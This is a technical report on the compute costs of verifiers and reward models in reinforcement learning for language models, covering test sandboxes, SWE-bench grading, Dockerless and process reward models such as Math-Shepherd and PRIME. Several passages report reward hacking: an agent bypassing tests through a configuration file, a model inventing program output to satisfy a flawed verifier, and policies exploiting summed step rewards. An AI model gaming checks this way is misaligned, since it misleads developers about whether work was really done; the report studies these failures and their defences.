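How useful a critic is depends partly on the resources each rollout uses outside the training GPUs. Software agents can use a lot of them, because the agent needs a computer to work on and the reward usually comes from running tests. Tests add nothing to the PT count, but they take CPU time, waiting time and engineering work to set up the environments.

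### Matching a final answer

The verifier that needs the least compute compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. The policy puts its answer in a marked box, and a program extracts it and uses an algebra library to check whether it equals the reference, because the same number can be written in different ways, such as 1/2 and 0.5. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which describes training models on mathematics and code, reports that 64 worker processes checked 1,024 answers in 3.9 seconds. In the 8-billion-parameter example, this would add 2% to a synchronous step of 185 seconds.

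Checking is this fast only for suitable problems. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) removed proofs, which are hard to check, and multiple-choice questions, which are easy to guess. To catch errors in the reference answers, they had DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, attempt each problem up to eight times and kept only problems where the majority answer matched the reference. The verifier takes almost no compute during training, but this filtering required as many as eight rollouts per problem beforehand.

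### Running a program against test cases

With the same number of workers, *AceReason-Nemotron* needed 552.4 seconds to check 1,024 programs, 142 times as long as for the mathematics answers. A program earns the reward only if it passes every test case within a time limit. A correct program must therefore run on all of them, and a program stuck in an endless loop can occupy a worker until the limit. Each training step in the 8-billion-parameter example would take four times as long if it had to wait 552 seconds for rewards. *AceReason-Nemotron* trained on mathematics and code in separate stages so that the mathematics updates would not have to wait for code to be checked.

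Wang and colleagues also used separate stages, and they computed code rewards asynchronously so that this could overlap with other work. For a batch of 1,024 programs on eight machines with eight H100 GPUs each, this reduced the average verification time from 1,172.4 seconds to 416.2. Overlapping doesn't reduce the work of running the tests, so the lower figure probably measures the time still spent waiting for them.

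Better CPU scheduling can shorten the checking. In *ScaleBox*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a system that checks many programs at once and runs each program's test cases in parallel. They compared it with SandboxFusion, an earlier sandbox system, and with the code execution built into verl, an open-source training framework. The comparison used 8,192 Python problems and machines with 64 CPU cores each.

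| System | Machines | Programs per second | Time for 1,024 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SandboxFusion | 1 | 14.9 | 69 s |
| verl's own execution | 1 | 24.7 | 41 s |
| ScaleBox | 1 | 39.3 | 26 s |
| ScaleBox | 3 | 62.1 | 16 s |

On one machine, ScaleBox was 59% faster than verl's own execution. Tripling the number of machines made it only another 58% faster. Even the slowest system in this comparison was about eight times as fast as the code checking in *AceReason-Nemotron*, which used different problems, tests and time limits. A developer therefore has to measure verification speed on the actual training data.

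### Scoring one software repair

A software-repair task gives the agent a description of a bug and the repository that contains it. The best-known collection is SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from real projects. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how Amazon scores such rollouts in production:

1. The training software creates a sandbox from the task's image, a packaged file system with the repository and the software it depends on.
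2. The policy alternates between generating text and running commands or editing files. The sandbox preserves files and running processes between commands.
3. When the policy stops, the software extracts a patch, which lists the changes to the original code. It excludes test-configuration files, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests.
4. The software creates a separate grading sandbox from the same image and restores the official tests. It also checks settings such as network access, memory and time limits.
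5. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests. The reward is zero if a test fails or the patch doesn't apply. If the infrastructure fails, the software tries again, so that the policy isn't penalised for it.
6. The software deletes both sandboxes and sends the reward to the training GPUs.

The agent needs the sandbox in steps 1 and 2 whatever the source of the reward. Only steps 3 to 5 are part of grading, so a measurement of "sandbox time" can greatly overstate the verifier's compute. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also separates the two, but measures the environment's compute and excludes the reward's.

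### Time spent acting and time spent grading

An agent's sandbox is idle most of the time. In Amazon's runs, it spent 74% to 91% of its time waiting for the model to generate the next action. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) similarly reports that about 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used no more than 5% of the CPU capacity they had requested, averaged over their lifetimes. The median sandbox lasted 15 to 17 minutes.

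Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 training steps to find out what the training GPUs were waiting for. For each wait, they identified the rollout whose completion ended it and measured what that rollout had been doing. In three of Amazon's production campaigns, the training GPUs spent 65% to 78% of each step waiting for data.

| Activity | Share of step time |
|---|---|
| Starting the agent's sandbox | at most 0.9% |
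| Starting a fresh grading sandbox | 4.5–6.8% |
| Running one test suite | 8–11% |
| Running two test suites | 38% |

With one test suite, grading therefore took roughly 13% to 18% of the step. Eliminating it would save less, because the training GPUs would often have to wait for another rollout instead.

Much of the start-up time goes to copying images, which were between 1.3 and 8.4 GB in one of Amazon's tests. Creating a sandbox took a median of 17.4 seconds if the machine had to download the image and 4.1 seconds if it already had a copy. When Amazon kept grading sandboxes ready in advance, the typical wait for one fell from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds, but the runs reserved 2.46 times as much CPU time. After the first step, steps were 8.7 seconds shorter on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21.0 seconds longer, so the experiment doesn't show that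 training became faster.

Environments can take far longer to start when they time out. *RollArt* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench with 32 GPUs. An iteration took 366 seconds on average when everything worked, and generation accounted for only 54% of that. When environments timed out, the average rose to 513 seconds, and starting environments took 78% of the rollout time. This delay would have occurred with any reward, since the agents needed those environments to act.

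### CPUs and prices

Amazon's controlled runs with 16 GPUs kept 128 rollouts in progress and reserved two virtual CPUs and 8 GiB of memory for each agent's sandbox. That comes to 16 virtual CPUs and 64 GiB per GPU, not counting the grading sandboxes. Yan and colleagues estimate that, at list prices, sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs, depending on whether they divide the cost of shared machines by CPU or by memory.

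Sharing CPUs can reduce this further. Amazon reserves all the CPU capacity each sandbox requests, although a sample of its sandboxes used only about a tenth of it. DeepSeek instead lets many mostly idle sandboxes share the same cores. One unit of its platform has about 30,000 cores and has run about 380,000 sandboxes at once, or nearly 13 per core. Memory then becomes a tighter constraint, because an idle sandbox still keeps its files and processes.

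Some verifiers need their own GPUs. *CUDA Agent* (2026) trained a model with 23 billion active parameters to write fast GPU programs, using a reward that depends on their measured speed. Compilation ran on CPUs, but checking and timing the programs required a separate pool of 128 GPUs.

### Dockerless: three reward sources in one training loop

The largest part of the work for test-based rewards may come before training starts. Someone has to build an image for every repository, install its dependencies, find the relevant tests and write scripts to run them. Many private and older repositories have no usable tests. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tests with a 9-billion-parameter language model that inspects the repository but never runs the patch.

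The verifier receives the bug description, a correct reference patch and the policy's patch. It writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect or what else the change might break. For each question, a sub-agent (a separate session of the same model) searches the repository with read-only commands and returns an answer with evidence. After reading the answers, the model gives a verdict of 1 for a correct patch or 0 for an incorrect one. The reward uses the model's raw scores for these two tokens, ℓ₁ and ℓ₀:

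reward = exp(ℓ₁) / (exp(ℓ₀) + exp(ℓ₁))

This is the probability of a 1 when only the two verdicts are possible. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the average of two independent evaluations.

Training the verifier still required tests. A larger model, GLM-5, produced example evaluations for 3,700 bugs, and Zeng and colleagues kept only those whose verdicts matched the test results. Tests are therefore needed for one fixed set of repositories. Once trained, the verifier can grade patches for other repositories without tests, but it needs a reference patch for every bug.

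Zeng and colleagues then trained the same 9-billion-parameter policy in three separate runs, taking the reward from the real tests, Dockerless, or the DeepSWE Verifier, an earlier model that scores patches without looking at the repository. The 7,680 rollouts they timed took an average of 2,308 seconds, or about 38 minutes, while grading took between 41 and 180 seconds depending on the source. Grading with Dockerless was slowest, at 7.2% of the combined rollout and grading time. The distributions of total time were almost identical for the three sources, because rollouts near the time limit dominated all of them.

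The share of time understates how much Dockerless computes. In its training examples, each sub-agent took between 4 and 30 turns. If this holds during reinforcement learning, two evaluations with two to four questions each would take 16 to 240 turns, while the rollout itself is limited to 150. The verifier is as large as the policy, so its computation could be a substantial fraction of that used for generation, or exceed it. It takes little time because the sub-agents run in parallel, but they need GPUs, which running tests does not.

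The table gives the percentage of bugs each agent fixed on three versions of SWE-bench, all measured with real tests.

| Agent | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| Trained with the DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Trained with Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Trained with real tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

Dockerless came close to the real tests, but 50 steps of reinforcement learning improved the agents only slightly in each of these runs. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the gain was 1.2 points with Dockerless and 1.9 with tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a difference of 0.4 points there is two tasks. The runs also differed in more than the reward, since the agent trained with real tests worked in fully equipped environments, while the other two worked in a minimal system without the projects'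 dependencies.

Much of the verifier's computation may be unnecessary. On patches for SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless has an AUC of 81.0%, meaning it scores a random correct patch above a random incorrect one 81% of the time. The AUC is 78.3% without any questions, and slightly lower with six or eight questions than with four. Exploring the repository probably takes most of the 180 seconds but adds less than three points to the AUC. None of the three training runs used a version without questions, so it is unclear how much the difference affects the trained agent.

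The lack of a working environment seems to matter more for compiled languages. In a related comparison of supervised fine-tuning, agents trained on rollouts from full environments had bug-fix rates 7.0 percentage points higher in Rust and 13.3 points higher in C. Zeng and colleagues suggest that those rollouts included useful compiler error messages. For Python and the other common languages in the comparison, the difference was at most 2.5 points.

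Wang and colleagues had also avoided running tests for software repair, because managing many containers had limited earlier projects to about 10,000 distinct tasks. As with Dockerless, the obstacle was providing environments at scale, not the time that tests take during training. The reward was a 72-billion-parameter model's estimate of the probability that the policy's patch and the reference patch meant the same thing, unless the policy's patch was invalid, unchanged from the original code or identical to the reference.

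### When grading delays training

The earlier example of a scorer that takes a minute per response follows a general rule: grading delays an asynchronous run only when its throughput falls below the throughput of rollouts. If R rollouts finish per second and each takes g seconds to grade, the system needs at least

N = R × g

gradings in progress at once. With only n in progress, the queue grows by R − n/g rollouts every second until the system has to slow down or discard some.

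The asynchronous version of the 8-billion-parameter example produces about 14 responses per second. One machine running ScaleBox could check 39 programs per second on its test problems, which is more than enough. SandboxFusion could check 15, which is barely enough. The 64 workers in *AceReason-Nemotron* checked fewer than 2 programs per second, so that setup would need more than seven times as many workers. Policies that write much longer responses to coding problems would produce fewer per second and need less checking capacity.

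Software agents' rollouts are so long that grading can easily keep up with them. If 512 rollouts are in progress and each takes 2,308 seconds, one finishes about every 4.5 seconds. A grader that takes 180 seconds then needs only 40 evaluations running at once. A developer could also run a second grader in parallel, such as one that checks for tampering with the tests, without lengthening the wait. The extra cost would be the hardware to run it.

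The rule assumes that a new rollout can start as soon as another finishes generating. Some systems limit the number of rollouts in progress and count a rollout as in progress until it has a reward. With a limit of C rollouts, an average generation time of r seconds and a grading time of g seconds, throughput is C/(r + g), so every second of grading lowers it. At 180 seconds per rollout, Dockerless would reduce throughput by 7.2% in such a system unless the operator raised the limit.

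Sandbox capacity also has to cover peaks in demand. In one of Amazon's campaigns, requests for new sandboxes averaged 1.8 per second but reached 132 in a single second when two runs started together. Another Amazon experiment limited the pool of grading sandboxes to 32 and replaced them at 0.3 per second. As a result, about half of the gradings had to wait for a new sandbox, with a median wait of 38.6 seconds, and obtaining grading sandboxes rose to 13.3% of step time.

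### Training GPUs that wait for generation

Generation was the main bottleneck in the larger runs that SemiAnalysis measured in mid-2026. For *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models on software tasks and recorded how long the training GPUs were idle.

| Policy | GPUs for training | GPUs for generation | Training GPUs idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 64 | 192 | 30% |
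| GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 32–48 | 24 | 30–60% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, different software | 32 | 64 | 60% |

In the run with 192 generating GPUs, the training GPUs could process 2.75 rollouts per second but received only 1.95. The system also started many more rollouts than it needed, mostly to avoid waiting for the longest, and discarded 60% of them. In the GLM-5 run, 55% of the problems were so easy that every rollout succeeded, making those groups uninformative. Faster tests would have done little about either inefficiency. *PEARL* (2026) likewise found that rollouts took 81.8% of the total time on SWE-bench, even with four times as many GPUs for rollouts as for training.

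A quota on sandboxes can slow a run even when they account for only a few per cent of the bill. Sandboxes became the bottleneck in the Qwen3-235B Instruct run when Chen and colleagues tried to run more rollouts at once. At 960 simultaneous rollouts, some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour. Returning to 96 avoided the failures but made generation inefficient. The cause was a resource limit on their account with Modal, which hosted the sandboxes. After Modal raised the limit, tests with many simultaneous sandboxes ran stably. Amazon had a similar problem with a hosted service that by default allowed 1,000 simultaneous sessions and 30 requests per second to start, stop or use them. Amazon obtained higher limits for starting and using sessions, but requests to stop them then reached about 117 per second, and rollouts timed out.

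### The cost of wrong verdicts

A fast verifier can still waste an entire training run if its rewards are wrong. Programs that compare a solution's output with a stored answer often reject correct solutions. Zheng and colleagues found that 14.6% of 34,757 programming problems needed a more flexible check, usually because several outputs were valid. On those problems, an exact comparison rejected 59% of the correct solutions.

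ScaleBox deals with this by having a language model write a checking program for each such problem before training. To save CPU time, it runs this program only when the exact comparison fails. In a test on 27 difficult problems, checking programs from four language models accepted at least 90% of correct solutions and rejected at least 84% of incorrect ones. Zheng and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,200 problems whose own reference solutions failed the exact comparison. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 25.1% to 33.2% with the new checks but only to 27.2% without them. On the full set of 26,000 problems, few of which needed the new checks, the checks added one to two points.

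Accepting wrong solutions can do more lasting damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic problems with decimals and deliberately introduced errors into an otherwise perfect verifier. With an accurate verifier, the models improved from about 20% correct to 90%. The effect of the errors depended on their type:

- Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result.
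- Consistently rejecting correct answers in a particular format also caused only a delay, because the models learned to avoid the format. Even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and continued to improve.
- Accepting answers that were merely close to the right one caused learning to stop early. After about 50 steps, the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer, so the rewards no longer distinguished good attempts from bad ones.
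- Accepting any response that contained the word "python" caused performance to collapse. The model learned to write code and make up its output instead of doing the arithmetic.

The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict final performance. When Egashira and colleagues accepted close answers only on one side of the correct value, the verifier initially made fewer errors, but final performance was worse. They also found that the effect of accepting a particular phrase depended on how often the model already used it and whether responses containing it tended to be correct. A developer who measures a verifier's accuracy only on a fixed set of answers could miss the errors that matter most. These experiments used a simple task with artificial errors, and real verifiers may have several flaws at once.

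Using an accurate verifier occasionally can help. When learning had stopped early, replacing the flawed verifier with the accurate one at every tenth step restored most of the lost performance. If the accurate verifier needs ten times as much compute per rollout, this schedule roughly doubles the compute used for verification, while using the accurate verifier at every step would multiply it by ten. Preventing the collapse required the accurate verifier at every second step.

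Test suites sometimes reject correct patches and accept incorrect ones. Yan and colleagues ran the reference patches for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 15 received different verdicts depending on the execution conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox had no internet access. For two tasks, an empty patch passed the tests, so an agent could have earned the reward without doing anything. Amazon now checks before training that each task's reference patch passes and an empty patch fails. The check runs once per task, takes 4 to 8 minutes of sandbox time, and detects the worst errors before they affect any rollout.

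## Math-Shepherd and PRIME: scoring each step of a solution

Answer matchers and test suites score a rollout only once, after it ends. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, GRPO penalises the six good steps along with the bad one. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step separately, so training can discourage just the mistake. It can also give a low score to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, which matters for oversight because a developer may care how a model gets its results as well as whether they are correct.

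Given a problem and a partial solution, a typical PRM outputs a number between 0 and 1 that rates the latest step. PPO can then add a reward at the end of every step, not only at the end of the response. To rank whole solutions, developers usually take the lowest step score or multiply the scores together.

Developers need labels for individual steps to train a PRM, and the trained PRM then has to score every rollout. The labels have usually cost much more than the scoring.

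### Human labels

OpenAI paid people to label steps for PRM800K, a dataset of solutions to mathematics problems. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the labelers rated 1,085,590 steps in 101,599 solutions. After OpenAI removed the solutions it had used for quality control and those the labelers couldn't finish labeling, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained, or nearly 11 per solution. OpenAI hired only people who agreed with its own labels at least 75% of the time in a screening test.

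Despite this work, the dataset covers few rollouts by reinforcement-learning standards. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used 512 rollouts per step, so 75,000 solutions would have lasted for 146 of its 10,400 steps. People can label enough solutions to train a PRM once, but they can't label new ones fast enough to keep up with a policy that changes at every step.

### Math-Shepherd: labels from sampled completions

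In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the labelers with sampling. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To measure it, they have a language model, called the completer, continue the solution from that step several times, and a program compares the final answers with a reference answer. The soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. If three of eight completions succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

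If the completer is the policy itself, the soft label estimates the same quantity that a value network is meant to predict. A PRM trained on such labels is therefore much like a value network trained in advance and then frozen. The main difference is that RL fine-tuning uses the PRM's scores as rewards instead of as a baseline.

The arithmetic for the labels follows from the number of completions. Suppose a response has s steps of equal length, and the completer writes m completions from the end of each. A completion from an early step has to write almost the whole response, and one from a late step very little, so the average is about half a response. Writing a batch of full responses takes 2PT, so s × m half-length completions for each response take about

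s · m · PT

where P is now the size of the completer. Ten steps and eight completions take 80PT, eight times the 10PT base of a training step. (The exact figure is 72PT, because nothing remains to be written after the last step.)

The total also grows with the square of the response length if steps stay the same size, because a response twice as long has twice as many steps and each completion is twice as long. A 4,000-token response with 50-token steps has 80 steps, so labelling it with eight completions per step takes 640PT.

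Math-Shepherd's solutions were much shorter, with a limit of 512 tokens. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 of them, using a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight completions per step. If every solution had ten steps and reached the token limit, the labelling took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, equivalent to 380 training steps of the 8-billion-parameter example. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes a lot of computing resources, but say it still costs significantly less than human labelling.

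The labels are noisy. On 160 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, hard labels from four completions were right 86% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter completer and 85% with a 13-billion-parameter one. More completions made the hard labels less accurate, because a lucky completion can reach the right answer from a wrong step, but soft labels kept improving. A later pipeline for generating software tests, described in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), has a similar error rate. People checked 450 of its step labels and corrected 46.

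Wang and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO, using either the PRM or an outcome reward model, which gives one score for the whole solution. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MATH.

| Policy | Benchmark | Before PPO | Outcome reward model | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
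| LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B | MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |

The step scores added 0.8 to 2.4 points over the outcome reward model. The experiment didn't use a programmatic verifier as the reward, so it doesn't show whether step scores would have helped a policy that already had accurate outcome rewards.

The PRM also became less useful as the policy improved. Before PPO, choosing the best of 256 Mistral solutions by PRM score gave 37.3% accuracy on a subset of MATH, while taking the most common answer gave 35.1%. After PPO, the PRM gave 41.1% and the most common answer 42.3%. Wang and colleagues think the original PRM was too weak to supervise the stronger policy. Labelling the new policy's solutions might have fixed this, but would have required another round of completions.

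### Tree search makes labels cheaper

A PRM needs labels only up to the first mistake, so it isn't necessary to sample from every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, which finds the first mistake by binary search. It samples eight completions from the middle of a wrong solution. If any is right, the mistake is in the second half. If all are wrong, the mistake is probably in the first half. Repeating this on the remaining part finds which of 16 pieces contains the mistake in four rounds, which takes about 32PT instead of the 128PT for sampling from all 16.

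OmegaPRM also keeps the completions so that it can search them for mistakes. It arranges them in a tree of shared beginnings and prefers to search wrong solutions whose beginnings usually lead to right answers, since these contain avoidable mistakes. With the same compute, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels with OmegaPRM, compared with 200,000 by sampling from every step, a 75-fold difference. Binary search explains a factor of about four, so most of the saving probably came from reusing completions. In the earlier count, one label takes as much arithmetic as writing four whole solutions. A 75th of that is about a twentieth of a solution.

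The gain in quality was much smaller than the gain in quantity. Luo and colleagues used their PRMs to weight a vote among 64 solutions. On 500 MATH problems, Gemini Pro scored 69.4% with OmegaPRM's labels, 67.6% with PRM800K, and 67.2% with labels from every step, which was no better than an unweighted vote. Luo and colleagues didn't use the PRMs for reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge a PRM by the policy it helps to train, and that precise step labels are still hard to get.

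Some later projects used the saved compute to get more accurate labels. Younsi, Abubaker and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Diverse LLM Mathematical Reasoning via Automated PRM-Guided GFlowNets*, used the same kind of search with 96 completions per step, twelve times as many as Math-Shepherd. This produced about 100,000 examples, which they expanded to 2.1 million by reusing steps from the completions and giving similar steps consistent labels. *Athena* (2025) instead trains on a smaller dataset, keeping only labels on which a weak and a strong completer agree.

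### VinePPO: sampling in place of a value network

Sampled completions can also replace the value network during training. In VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.), the policy writes nine completions from the start of each step, and their average reward estimates the value at that point. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. If three of the nine completions that start before a step succeed, and seven of the nine that start after it do, every token in the step gets an advantage of 0.44. The policy isn't trained on the completions.

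VinePPO therefore samples completions as Math-Shepherd does, but at every training step. With ten steps per solution, the completions take about 90PT, while a value network as large as the policy takes 8PT. However, the value estimates are unbiased, need no training and always match the current policy. VinePPO also avoids storing the value network's model state, which Kazemnejad and colleagues put at 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model.

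Its estimates came within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, compared with at most about 65% for PPO's value network. They became more accurate towards the end of a solution, while the value network's predictions became less accurate. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO on both MATH and GSM8K, and needed fewer training steps to match PPO's best result:

| Policy | Reduction in training steps | Reduction in time | Implied time per step, relative to PPO |
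|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.8 times | 1.51 times | 1.9 times |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 9 times | 3.0 times | 3.0 times |

By the usual count, with a reference model and one pass over each batch, a VinePPO step takes 102PT and a PPO step 20PT, but the extra time per step is small by comparison. On this count, the 7-billion-parameter VinePPO run would have used about 80% more arithmetic than PPO to reach the same accuracy, although it finished in two thirds of the time. This is probably because the completions can run in parallel in very large batches, which use a GPU far more efficiently than ordinary generation.

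With the smaller model, raising the number of completions from one to three to nine slowed each training step but improved accuracy enough to shorten the whole run. These results come from short solutions and an ordinary value network that lacked the later fixes for long reasoning. For the 80-step response above, nine completions per step would take 720PT, and better advantage estimates probably could not make up for that.

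### PRIME: step scores from outcome labels

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, which trains a PRM during reinforcement learning without step labels, using only the outcome rewards that the run already computes. PRIME writes the reward in a form taken from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024).

The PRM in PRIME is an ordinary language model, πφ, that starts as a copy of the policy. For a whole response y, its score is

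r(y) = β log( πφ(y) / πref(y) )

where πref is a reference model and β is a constant, set to 0.05. Training raises this score for correct responses and lowers it for wrong ones. With o = 1 for a correct response and o = 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

loss = −[ o log σ(r(y)) + (1 − o) log(1 − σ(r(y))) ]

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The score therefore splits into one reward per token:

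r(yₜ) = β log( πφ(yₜ | earlier tokens) / πref(yₜ | earlier tokens) )

If the PRM gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token's reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If the PRM gave it 0.15 instead, the reward would be about −0.035. The two models are identical at the start of training, so every token's reward is zero.

To compute a token's advantage, PRIME subtracts a baseline, calculated from the other rollouts on the same prompt, from the token rewards and sums the results from that token to the end of the response. It then adds the ordinary outcome advantage, so the verifier's reward keeps its full weight. Most experiments used RLOO's baseline.

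A PRM the size of the policy takes 8PT of arithmetic per training step, 2PT to score the rollouts and 6PT for its update. A value network of the same size needs the same arithmetic and model state. The reference model adds another 2PT, but Cui and colleagues got similar training rewards when they instead used the policy's own log-probabilities, which the software has to compute anyway. They also tried scoring the rollouts again after the PRM's update, which adds 2PT. This made the PRM more accurate but hardly changed the policy's rewards.

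Cui and colleagues timed a 7-billion-parameter policy with 256 prompts and four rollouts per prompt:

| Part of the step | RLOO | RLOO with PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 282.4 s | 281.7 s |
| Policy update | 157.9 s | 156.6 s |
| PRM update | none | 150.9 s |
| Other | 90.4 s | 91.1 s |
| Whole step | 530.7 s | 680.3 s |
| Steps to reach the same training reward | 240 | about 96 |
| Total time | 35.4 hours | about 18 hours |

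PRIME made each training step 28% longer. (The paper's text gives 24%, which doesn't match its timings.) But it needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, so it took about half the time. It reduced arithmetic by less, about 28%, if a step takes 18PT with PRIME and 10PT without it. Moving the other models to CPU memory during the PRM's update avoided any increase in GPU memory use.

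After 240 steps, the average score on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks was 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% without it. PRIME had already reached 36.8% after 80 steps. The benefit depended on how advantages were computed, with PRIME adding 3.6 points to PPO but only 1.7 to GRPO. A developer who uses GRPO therefore can't assume the same halving of training time.

Cui and colleagues also used the same PRM as a value network, with its running total as the baseline. This gave an average score of 36.6%, compared with 35.8% for PPO with an ordinary value network and 39.4% for PPO with PRIME's rewards. They conclude that a PRM is more useful as a source of rewards than as a baseline, though they didn't compare it with any of the repaired value networks.

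The PRM has to keep learning as the policy trains. A frozen PRM became steadily less accurate at telling correct responses from wrong ones, while a PRM that learned from the latest rollouts became more accurate. Training the PRM on 500,000 additional examples beforehand led to a worse policy than starting with a copy of the initial model.

One reason to score steps is to catch wrong or dishonest reasoning even when the final answer is right. A person labelling steps can do this, but PRIME learns only from final answers, so it can penalise bad reasoning only to the extent that such reasoning tends to produce wrong answers. Math-Shepherd's labels have the same limitation.

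### The cost of running a trained scorer

A trained PRM can score every step in a single forward pass. Each position in a language model depends only on the tokens up to that point, so later steps don't change the scores of earlier ones. A frozen PRM as large as the policy therefore takes 2PT, the same as an outcome reward model. The PRM's size affects compute more than the number of scores does. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, whose forward pass takes about 20PT.

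Besta and colleagues warn that process rewards can need far more compute than this if they involve several forward passes or a tree search. The table compares ways of getting step-level feedback during training, assuming a ten-step, 4,000-token response and that every model is as large as the policy.

| Method | Extra arithmetic per training step |
|---|---|
| Frozen PRM, one pass over the finished response | 2PT |
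| Frozen model that reads the response and writes 500 tokens about each step | 4.5PT |
| PRIME, with the policy's log-probabilities as the reference | 8PT |
| Value network | 8PT |
| Frozen PRM, called again after each step without saving earlier calculations | 11PT |
| VinePPO, nine completions per step | 90PT |

A scorer that writes out its reasoning appears to add little overhead here because the table counts only arithmetic, not running time. In this example the scorer writes 5,000 tokens to judge a 4,000-token response, which could easily take as long as generating the response.

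### DeepSeek's objections and the replies

DeepSeek-AI avoided process rewards in R1 because of reward hacking and the burden of retraining the scorer. Cui and colleagues note that DeepSeek-AI had reached conclusions similar to theirs. They also point out that reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps, and that a wrong step can be useful if it rules out a bad approach.

Dividing the reasoning turned out to be the easier problem. Luo and colleagues cut solutions into pieces of similar length, hypothesizing that the boundaries need not be meaningful, and PRIME scores individual tokens.

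Useful mistakes are harder to handle. A label from sampled completions measures only whether the model can still reach the right answer, so it doesn't penalise a dead end from which the model can recover. But a model that reliably corrects itself can recover from almost any mistake, so nearly all its steps would get a hard label of 1, and binary search would have no clear first mistake to find.

PRIME tries to prevent reward hacking by updating the PRM continually, which requires no new labels. The evidence for this comes from much smaller runs than DeepSeek's. PRIME's longest comparison trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for 800 steps, or about 820,000 rollouts, while R1-Zero trained a 671-billion-parameter policy on 5.3 million rollouts. In PRIME's experiments without supervised fine-tuning, improvement levelled off after about 50 steps. Cui and colleagues suggest this happened because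 the responses had become less diverse.

Adding up step scores can also invite hacking. Suppose a PRM gives each of ten steps a score of 0.8, for a total of 8. If the policy spreads the same solution over 20 steps that score 0.7 each, the total rises to 14. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that summing imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors and lets a policy exploit steps with undeservedly high scores. It describes PURE, a method that transforms the step rewards to limit this. VinePPO avoids the problem by rewarding changes in value, which add up to the final reward minus the starting value however many steps a solution has.

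### Process rewards for agents

Step scores should be most useful for agents, whose rollouts can have dozens of actions and a single reward at the end. But sampling completions is much harder for agents. VinePPO depends on restarting from any point by giving the model the text so far, and Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that most reinforcement-learning environments can restart only from the beginning. To continue a software agent's rollout from its thirtieth command, the system would have to restore the files and running processes to their state at that point.

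Even with perfect snapshots, labelling would take too much sandbox time. The software-repair rollouts in the Dockerless experiments took 38 minutes on average. Labelling one rollout of 50 actions, with eight completions from each, would require 400 completions averaging about 19 minutes (half a full rollout), or roughly 130 sandbox-hours.

PRIME's approach transfers more easily because it needs no restarts. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) computes the same log-probability ratio for each action instead of each token. It trains the PRM on pairs of rollouts for the same task, so that the better rollout gets the higher total. This removes the need for a reward of exactly 0 or 1, a requirement the paper describes as a limitation of PRIME. The reference model is the policy from just before the update, and the training software needs that policy's log-probabilities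 anyway. With a PRM as large as the policy, the method should therefore add about 8PT per pass over the rollouts and no sandbox time.

Another option is to have a language model label the steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses labels from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to train a PRM for agents that answer questions by searching for documents. QwQ labels the steps after a rollout is finished, so labelling needs no extra searches. When the researchers labelled 50 rollouts themselves, they agreed with QwQ on 84% of the steps.

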